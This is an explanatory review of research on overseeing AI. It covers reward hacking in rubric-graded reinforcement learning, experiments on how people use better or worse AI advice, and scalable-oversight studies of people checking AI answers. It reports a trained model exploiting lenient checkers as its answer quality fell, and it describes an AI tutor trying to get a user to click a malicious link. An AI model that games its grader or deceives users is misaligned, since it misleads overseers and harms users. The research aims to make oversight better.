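A stronger checker can still make training much safer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and science questions with two checkers, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Each checker scored answers against a rubric written for the question. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics, and credit from a checker counted as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

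On medical questions, 39% of the credits newly earned from the weak checker were wrong early in training, and 65% were wrong by the end. With the strong checker, between 15% and 21% were wrong throughout. The checkers typically erred by giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic. Both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak checker peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the model trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end.

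Even the strong checker couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted material. Overall quality fell roughly half as much in training with the strong checker as with the weak one. These quality ratings also come from AI judges, so it would be useful to know whether doctors and scientists agree.

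A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between these likelihoods narrows as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak checker, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the checker's own scores kept rising. Developers could use this to decide when to stop training. But it wouldn't reveal a bad rubric, because with the strong checker the gap kept narrowing even as the answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

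## Workers given better and worse AI advice

During training, a model has to learn from whatever score its checker gives, but a person can ignore an AI's advice. The person's final decision therefore depends on how closely they look at the case and how much weight they give the advice, and better advice can change both. Two studies compared people who made the same kind of decision with a better or a worse AI. One attributed the problems it found to people trusting the better AI too much, and the other to people trusting it too little.

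### Recruiters and résumés

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters clicked to open the parts of each application, and the website recorded their clicks and time. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

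One randomly chosen group had no AI. The other three got recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and each group's instructions stated its tool's accuracy. The 85% tool was the winning entry in an earlier contest among about 400 software engineers, and the 75% tool combined two middling entries from the same contest.

The recruiters assessed four applications without AI and then eight with it, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32, which had no feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

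| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool did slightly better than those with the 85% tool. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the weighted score, which gives more credit for being confident and right, is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 50% longer on each application, although they didn't open significantly more of its sections.

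The weaker tool raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by 3.1 points and less experienced recruiters' accuracy by 0.4 points. The nearly perfect tool helped the less experienced more, raising their accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 10.9 points for experienced recruiters. Experienced recruiters were apparently more willing to overrule the AI, which is a mistake when the AI is almost always right. But recruiters rated their own experience after finishing the task, so comparisons between these groups are less reliable than comparisons between the randomly assigned ones.

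### How better advice can reduce effort

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort. The AI's signal gives the probability that a candidate is good. The recruiter can act on that signal or check the candidate, which takes effort C, between 0 and ½, and always gives the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1, checking is worth 1 − C and relying on the AI is worth the probability that it is right. The recruiter therefore checks only when that probability is below 1 − C.

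Suppose C is 0.2. If the recruiter has a 70% chance of being right using the AI's signal alone, the recruiter checks, because 1 − C is 0.8, which is more than 0.7, and always gets the right answer. If a better AI raises that chance to 85%, the recruiter stops checking and is right only 85% of the time. The recruiter is better off, with 0.85 instead of 0.8, but the employer gets worse decisions.

In this model, accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter always checks, and when the AI never errs, but it dips in between. The model also implies that underestimating the AI can only improve decisions, since it leads to more checking. Both results depend on the assumption that effort always gives the right answer. Dell’Acqua notes that if effort only made a right answer more likely, the dip would remain, but accuracy would be higher with a flawless AI than with a useless one.

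The model only partly fits the data. It predicts the most effort when there is no useful advice, yet recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no AI, and those with the 75% tool spent much longer. So the group with the weaker tool was the unusual one, possibly because people have to work out whether to believe doubtful advice.

### Doubts about the recruiter study

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters given the 85% tool would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They overruled some of them, which lowered accuracy to 74%. The economist's summary that better AI made recruiters worse also leaves out this comparison. Collins concludes that the recruiters relied on the tool too little and that an employer should remove people from a prediction task like this one.

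Collins also notes that the instructions described each group's tool differently. They said the 85% tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% tool had performed "well" and made "some". The wording might have affected the recruiters more than the numbers did. Collins expects the finding about time to hold up better than the one about accuracy, and suggests repeating the experiment with the descriptions mixed.

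The study doesn't seem to have a journal version or a direct replication. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later retrospective from the HBS AI Institute, still cites the 2022 working paper and repeats the claim that recruiters with the weaker tool learned its weaknesses and improved. Dell'Acqua's own breakdown gives little support for this, because the weaker tool's advantage over no AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second.

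Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool followed its advice only 53% of the time, which is also puzzling. A recruiter who ignored the tool and was right 72.3% of the time would agree with it on about 61% of applications, if their mistakes and the tool's were unrelated. Either recruiters sometimes deliberately disagreed with the tool, or the measure captures something other than plain agreement.

### Counting the same evidence twice

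A person can also make worse decisions with an AI while trying just as hard. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models someone who chooses between two equally likely answers by adding the AI's evidence to their own. If both rest on the same misleading clue, the person may take the AI's agreement as independent support and count the clue twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

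The model uses these quantities:

- τH and τA are the strength of the human's and the AI's evidence. Either one alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- β is trust, a multiplier on the weight the person gives the AI's evidence. At 1 there is no discount, and below 1 the person undertrusts the AI.
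- α is awareness of the overlap. It runs from 0 for someone who treats the two sets of evidence as independent to 1 for someone who allows for the overlap fully.

When α is 0, the person's accuracy with the AI is Φ(s), where

s = (τH + βτA) / √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA))

The numerator measures how strongly the combined evidence points to the right answer on average. The denominator measures the noise, and its last term, 2βλτA, is the noise added by double counting.

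Take a person with τH = 1, who is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an AI whose evidence overlaps heavily with theirs (λ = 0.8). The person doesn't discount the AI (β = 1). With no AI, s is 0.707. An AI with τA = 0.2 lowers it to about 0.688, because it adds little new evidence and a good deal of repetition. At τA = 1.25, s has risen to 0.772, but the AI alone has 0.791. In terms of accuracy:

| Strength of the AI's evidence (τA) | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who weighs everything correctly |
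|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.4% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| 0.6 | 70.8% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| 1.25 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 78.5% |

The last column never falls below 76.0% or below the AI's own accuracy, because someone who weighs the evidence correctly does at least as well as they would by ignoring the AI or by relying on it entirely. At τA = 0.2, the ideal weights are about 0.96 for the person's evidence and 0.23 for the AI's. At τA = 1.25, the AI already has everything the person knows, so the ideal weight on the person's evidence is zero.

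### Three regions

For people who neglect the overlap, Kong and colleagues divide the possibilities into three regions. In the example, the person does best alone when τA is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and about 1.16 the person and AI together do best, and above 1.16 the AI does best alone. The first boundary has a simple formula. The AI helps only if

τA > τH × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

The right-hand side is positive only when λ is greater than 1 − β/2, so an AI that the person fully trusts can do harm only if the person already knows more than half of its evidence.

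This is a much narrower warning than Dell'Acqua's. In the example, making the AI stronger lowers the person's accuracy only until τA reaches about 0.23, when the AI alone would be right about 63% of the time, and every improvement after that raises it. The loss is also small, at most 0.6 of a percentage point. In this model, the problem with a strong AI is instead that the person who has the final say makes its answers worse.

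If trust in the AI (β) drops to 0.5, the AI does harm only when τA is below 0.2, rather than below 0.6, because the person gives the repeated evidence less weight. But the AI alone also starts to outperform the team at a slightly lower τA, about 1.12. Some distrust therefore protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it also means they use less of what a strong AI could add. Kong and colleagues also point out that an AI trained to supply what people miss could improve joint decisions without becoming more accurate itself.

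### Quiz questions with two chatbots

Kong and colleagues then estimated these quantities from an existing experiment, reported in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, without being told which. They earned 10 cents for each right answer. Some had to answer a question themselves before using the chatbot, while others could use it immediately.

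The data cover 643 workers, but Kong and colleagues' estimates come from 315 of them. These workers answered first, and the analysis uses 2,199 cases in which the chatbot then recommended a definite answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2% before the chatbot to 82.4% after, a gain of 21 points. The results by chatbot were:

| Chatbot | Chatbot alone | Worker with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
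| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Workers advised by GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. They finished with the right answer in 51 cases where it had recommended a wrong one, but with a wrong answer in 89 cases where it had been right. With Llama, the counts were 74 and 66, not a clear difference. Workers' final answers were still better with the stronger chatbot, so there is no sign here that a better AI made people less accurate.

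The estimate of β is 0.285, so workers gave the AI about a quarter of the ideal weight. To see how this affected accuracy, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where worker and chatbot disagreed. It picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's usual accuracy on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, evidently because reading Llama's actual answers helped the workers more than making better use of averages helped the rule.

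The one-quarter figure probably overstates how much workers distrust the AI. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting the right answers, but a worker saw only one conversation. Someone who can't tell which questions the chatbot is good at will seem to give its evidence too little weight, even if they trust it in general. The questions also had four options, while the model is designed for two.

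Double counting mattered little. The preferred estimates of overlap are 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with most of it in mathematics and almost none in moral reasoning. A second method gave higher estimates, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, but even these are far below the overlap of about 0.86 that the model requires for harm when β is 0.285. The data also reject the hypothesis that workers completely ignored the overlap, though the two methods give very different estimates of how aware of it they were. ChatBench therefore gives good evidence that workers underused the advice, but it doesn't test the theory's most surprising claim, that a weak AI can lower a person's accuracy.

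Chang and colleagues' comparison of the two chatbots gives another reason why a better AI may improve people's answers less than its own test scores suggest. When given the full questions, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama on average. When people used the chatbots, the gap was nine points for those who could start with the chatbot and five for those who answered before using it. People sometimes described a question ambiguously, which made it harder for the chatbot to answer correctly. But they also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes that they could catch.

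### Too much trust and too little

The two diagnoses can both be true, because effort and trust are separate. A recruiter can read an application carelessly and still overrule the AI. Inattention alone can't explain the recruiters' 74%, since a recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. Judging by the published averages, about seven in ten of the recommendations that recruiters overruled with that tool were right. Recruiters may have read the applications too carelessly and also trusted their own judgment too much.

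The experiments were also suited to finding different problems. In the ChatBench cases that Kong and colleagues used, people had worked on the question before the chatbot replied, so the chatbot couldn't reduce the effort behind their first answer. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, however, had the recommendation while they assessed the application. Kong and colleagues' model likewise treats the strength of the person's evidence as fixed, while in Dell'Acqua's model it depends on the quality of the AI.

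In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants judged whether statements were true or false. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true and could follow a link to search for evidence. When the estimate was close to 0% or 100%, they put in less effort. The same participants also gave the estimate too little weight, and would have been right more often if they had simply followed it.

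The drop in effort was too small to make better information harmful. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy at each level of the AI's stated probability and found a curve that bends upwards at both ends. With that shape, average accuracy doesn't fall when a vague estimate of 70% is replaced with more informative estimates of 50% in half the cases and 90% in the other half. Dell'Acqua's result would require a curve that bends downwards somewhere. The results may differ because of the task or the participants, or because the recruiter result is partly chance.

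Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low weight people give AI advice to overconfidence. Their participants responded to the AI's estimates about as strongly as they should have, but gave too much weight to their own impressions. Telling such people that the AI is reliable might not help much, because they already believe it. The finding also complicates Kong and colleagues' reading of β as trust in the AI, since people can give its advice little weight because they are overconfident in their own judgment.

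What people believe about the AI can matter in other settings. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited time between doing each project well and doing more projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, a better one raises their total output because they move time to where it is most useful. If they underestimate it, output still rises, but more slowly. If they overestimate it, they can cut their effort so much that a better AI lowers output. These results are theoretical, and they don't obviously apply to Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who knew how accurate their tools were.

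Average trust also hides cases where people trust the AI too much or too little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where a model had low confidence and showed them its two most likely answers. When the model's preferred answer was right, this raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%, so they still missed many answers that the model had right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted a wrong answer from the model more than half the time. Raising or lowering trust in every case would fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

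People may rely on AI too little more often than they rely on it too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this across many kinds of human-AI work, although the pattern varied a lot with the setting. Under-reliance would also help explain why human-AI teams performed worse on average in a meta-analysis that Kong and colleagues cite. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and a person can follow good advice more often without getting better at spotting them.

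Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement for fact-checking was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send the uncertain statements to people. A second round of the experiment confirmed this, and accuracy was within 1.6 points of their predictions for all five arrangements they tried. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added almost nothing. In a 2026 revision, they estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that summer, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

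## People checking AI answers with AI help

In the résumé and quiz experiments, people answered questions themselves and could use or ignore an AI's advice. An overseer instead must decide whether to accept an answer the AI has already produced. If the AI knows the subject better than the overseer, one idea is to give the overseer AI help with the checking. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight."

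In an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who discussed hard questions with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, people were right more often after short conversations than after long ones. This suggests that people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy involves no real checking, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. The pattern may have other causes, since hard questions probably lead to longer conversations. It also didn't appear in the other half of the data, which was about stories too long to read in the time allowed.

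### Hearing both sides

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions that most participants couldn't answer unaided. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants made a guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually right. Half of them also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

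The initial guesses were right 55% of the time, and the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. People who only talked to the model reached 69%, significantly lower than if they had accepted its direct answers. Those who also read the two arguments reached 73%, which was not significantly different from 69% or 75%. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, without a similar drop when it was right. But the probabilities these participants gave for their final answers were less accurate.

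In 72 cases, participants gave the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. A more consistent model would give participants fewer contradictions to notice, even when it was wrong.

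### GPT-4's advice on checking GPT-4

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. It had 106 participants, all freelancers in the UK, who answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks for $17.50 each. Every question had four steps:

1. Participants gave a probability for each of the two answers.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer.
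3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities.

One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The guidance for participants was to look up the exact meaning of the verb in each sentence first, and to give lower priority to checking the phrases the sentences shared.

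Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting all of them. In the first wave of 67 people, the guidance group did significantly worse (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared in the second wave, which had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for the most right answers. The study therefore gives good evidence that the guidance didn't help much, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

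The guidance made people less willing to move towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no less willing when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the guidance was poor. Experts reviewed it for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%.

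Online research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. In the published conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026), one participant who had accepted a wrong answer explained that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding no contradiction is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have found one in a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search finds an apparent contradiction for 5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Finding none should raise the chance only to 78%. If the search instead found one for 80% of wrong answers, finding none would raise the chance to 93%. Someone who thinks a search catches most wrong answers when it actually catches few will become far too confident.

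Careful research can raise confidence in a particular wrong answer, but it should lower average confidence across many wrong answers. In the first example, the average falls from 75% to 71%. The participants' confidence rose instead, which suggests that they misjudged what they found. However, the experiment included only 12 wrong answers, so misleading web pages on a few of the topics could also explain part of the rise.

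A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more than those in the main experiment. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best.

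### Quotations without the verdict

GPT-4 gave its guidance together with its answer and reasoning. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested these kinds of help separately in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked online raters to decide whether sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of usable runs that agreed as its confidence.

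The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. The next round of the experiment therefore concentrated on these. Separate groups of about 72 raters each saw different parts of the fact-checker's output:

| Help shown | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
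|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The same, with reasoning, a verdict and the AI's confidence | No significant change | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Verdict and confidence only | No significant change | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
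| Two full analyses with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The figure of about 45% follows from the other numbers in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than a coin toss when it was wrong. The selected quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy, and they could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

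The two opposing analyses did little to mislead people, but they didn't help either. Raters saw twice as much text as with any other kind of help, so they may have ignored the analyses. People may find two arguments easier to use if they can chat with a model after reading them, as in the first confirmation-bias experiment.

The rates in the table also suggest that showing people the AI's full output (quotations, reasoning and a verdict) is rarely the best choice. If those rates stayed the same however often the AI was right, people would do better with only the quotations until the AI was right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would do better than people with either kind of help.

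Jain and colleagues also tried Agarwal and colleagues' division of work, sending people only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. This combination was right on 91.3% of all the sentences when people had the quotations and decided by majority vote, compared with 89.3% when people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gains look somewhat better than they would on new ones.

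The quotations no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when raters had more experience. Unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences in that round, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Help that improves a novice's checking may therefore be useless or harmful to an experienced rater.

Raters were still significantly less accurate on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdict, even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right.

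### Two suggested answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested people on questions ranging from science and long stories to logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 low-confidence questions analysed, these suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

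Overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The researchers describe the uneven gains as over-reliance. When the model's preferred answer was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right in 22% of cases, compared with 29% for those who rejected it. Those who adopted one were presumably sometimes right because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Average accuracy on these questions didn't fall, so the suggestions caused no net harm there, but they didn't help people catch errors. That is a milder problem than the damage that verdicts and reasoning did in the fact-checking experiment.

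The gap between the two gains is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on questions the model got wrong runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, and it overlaps the interval for questions the model got right.

The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. For example, a reader who had missed a detail in a long story could look for the passage that supported a suggested answer. On tedious problems, people sometimes accepted a suggestion to avoid doing the work. They also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

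### Why a wrong explanation persuades

A fluent explanation gives a reader reasons to accept an answer. People often judge an unfamiliar argument by whether it is clear, specific and consistent. Those signs can be useful when the writer is a person, because someone who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to write about it in detail. They are less useful when the writer is a language model, because it can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

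An explanation of a wrong answer can also be mostly true. It might describe a law correctly, quote it accurately and make one mistake in applying it to the facts. A non-expert will tend to check the easiest claims first, find them true and become more confident in the conclusion. Recchia and colleagues suspect that their participants did this. One participant researched exceptions to the hearsay rule, decided that several applied and saw no reason to choose the other answer over GPT-4's, which was wrong.

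The AI's account can also direct attention away from the real question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* tested a method in which GPT-5-mini divided each problem into smaller ones and people helped with those on which it had low confidence. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered all ten correctly without noticing the deception.

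The verdict seems to matter as well as the explanation. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a verdict and reasoning together caused a statistically significant loss when the AI was wrong, but neither did alone. The verdict gives the reader a conclusion, and the reasoning makes it harder to think of an alternative. By contrast, the AI judges in Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment were more likely to reject a recommendation when it came with a detailed account.

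Explanations may be safer when they point to evidence people can check. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, while verifiable evidence reduced it. They also cite findings that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so a reader who finds no flaw in the explanation may have learned little about that process.

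### Court judgments with cited evidence

When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment for the company that sued. Staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, spending about four minutes on each to check more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases where the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

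The researchers built an assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model extracts relevant passages, and a program confirms that they appear in the court filings. The model then recommends whether to mark the requirement as satisfied and briefly explains why, citing the passages. Users can open the original page with the cited text highlighted.

The experiment had 66 law students, who trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group used the assistant:

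| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
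| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

With the assistant, students were 5.3 points more accurate on average and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. They did better than both unaided students and the AI on six of the seven requirements. But their lead over the AI was only one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that it was statistically significant.

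Students with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students judged correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its right recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For the five requirements with any real defects, the published rates imply that unaided students rejected about 130 sound items and missed 22 defects, while students with the assistant rejected about 70 and missed 14. By contrast, people using OpenAI's code critic reported more nonexistent bugs than they did alone.

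Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well students caught defects, because defects were rare. The chain of ownership was defective in six of the 204 reviews, and both groups missed three. Someone who approved every case would have been right 97% of the time on this requirement, compared with 93% for students with the assistant, but would have caught no defects.

The assistant gave people both verdicts and explanations, the combination that was so harmful in the fact-checking experiment, but it was right much more often. It scored between 87% and 98% on the seven requirements, while Jain and colleagues deliberately chose sentences on which their fact-checker was unsure. The law students could also compare a recommendation with a quotation from a closed set of documents, usually by looking for a date, amount or signature, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants had to search the open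 web and then apply unfamiliar law or medicine. The students were also fairly accurate without help, so they had some basis of their own for rejecting bad advice.

The court experiment didn't include a version without citations, so it can't separate the effect of citations from the effects of the easier task and the more accurate AI. The students were also new to this work and used the assistant for only one session. Over months of use, court staff might get better at spotting its mistakes or stop looking for them. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

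### People and AI against the better of the two

The most widely cited summary of such experiments is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It compares people working with AI to people alone, and then to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Zhang and Shrestha made the same two comparisons for pairs of models.

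*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. As in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the combination did better than people alone but not better than the AI alone.

The meta-analysis measured differences in standard deviations to combine scores from different kinds of tasks. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination. If people and the AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment has probably been lucky, and the combination is compared with that higher score.

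People and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did worse on average in tasks that involved making decisions and better in tasks that involved creating content. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss on this comparison.

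Jain and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because people were already better than the AI on the sentences where quotations helped. The court study may be an exception. The AI was better than unaided students on every requirement, yet students using it scored slightly higher than the AI alone on most of them.

A larger update covers experiments with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, and they will repeat the process as new studies appear. The October 2026 version has 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone but 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. The average loss persists with newer AI, though the experiments usually tested models well behind those available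 by the time of the analysis.

The combination did better on both comparisons when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the fact-checking experiment, where quotations helped when the AI gathered the evidence and people judged it. Gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. This is compatible with the evidence that explanations mislead, because if explanations lead people to follow the AI more often, most people's accuracy will rise when the AI is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for further experiments, since studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

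The comparison with the better of the two relies on only the 171 of 1,955 results that included a score for the AI working alone, and the experiments that measured this may differ from those that didn't. The AI agents could also have missed or misread papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

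## AI judges of research proposals and papers

The law students in the court experiment could usually settle a doubt by finding a date or signature in the case file. Reviewers can't check a research proposal this way, because its worth depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. Companies that want to automate research would need models that can judge proposals, but so far even the best models have agreed only weakly with experts about them. The models' reviews of finished papers have been considerably better, although they contain more mistakes than those of the best human reviewers.

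### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They built the test in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic and worked out questions that might have motivated them. Baig and colleagues discarded the poor questions and added some of their own, which gave 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each.
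2. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them scored each set of three, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals to which one researcher had confidently given scores at least two points apart. They let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

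A model reads both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one that the researcher preferred.

The filtering was necessary because the researchers initially agreed so little. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among confident preferences after discussion, agreement was 68%. The two-point gap raised it further, and Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% for the final 92 pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took a score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the first researcher and checked whether the one the first researcher preferred scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

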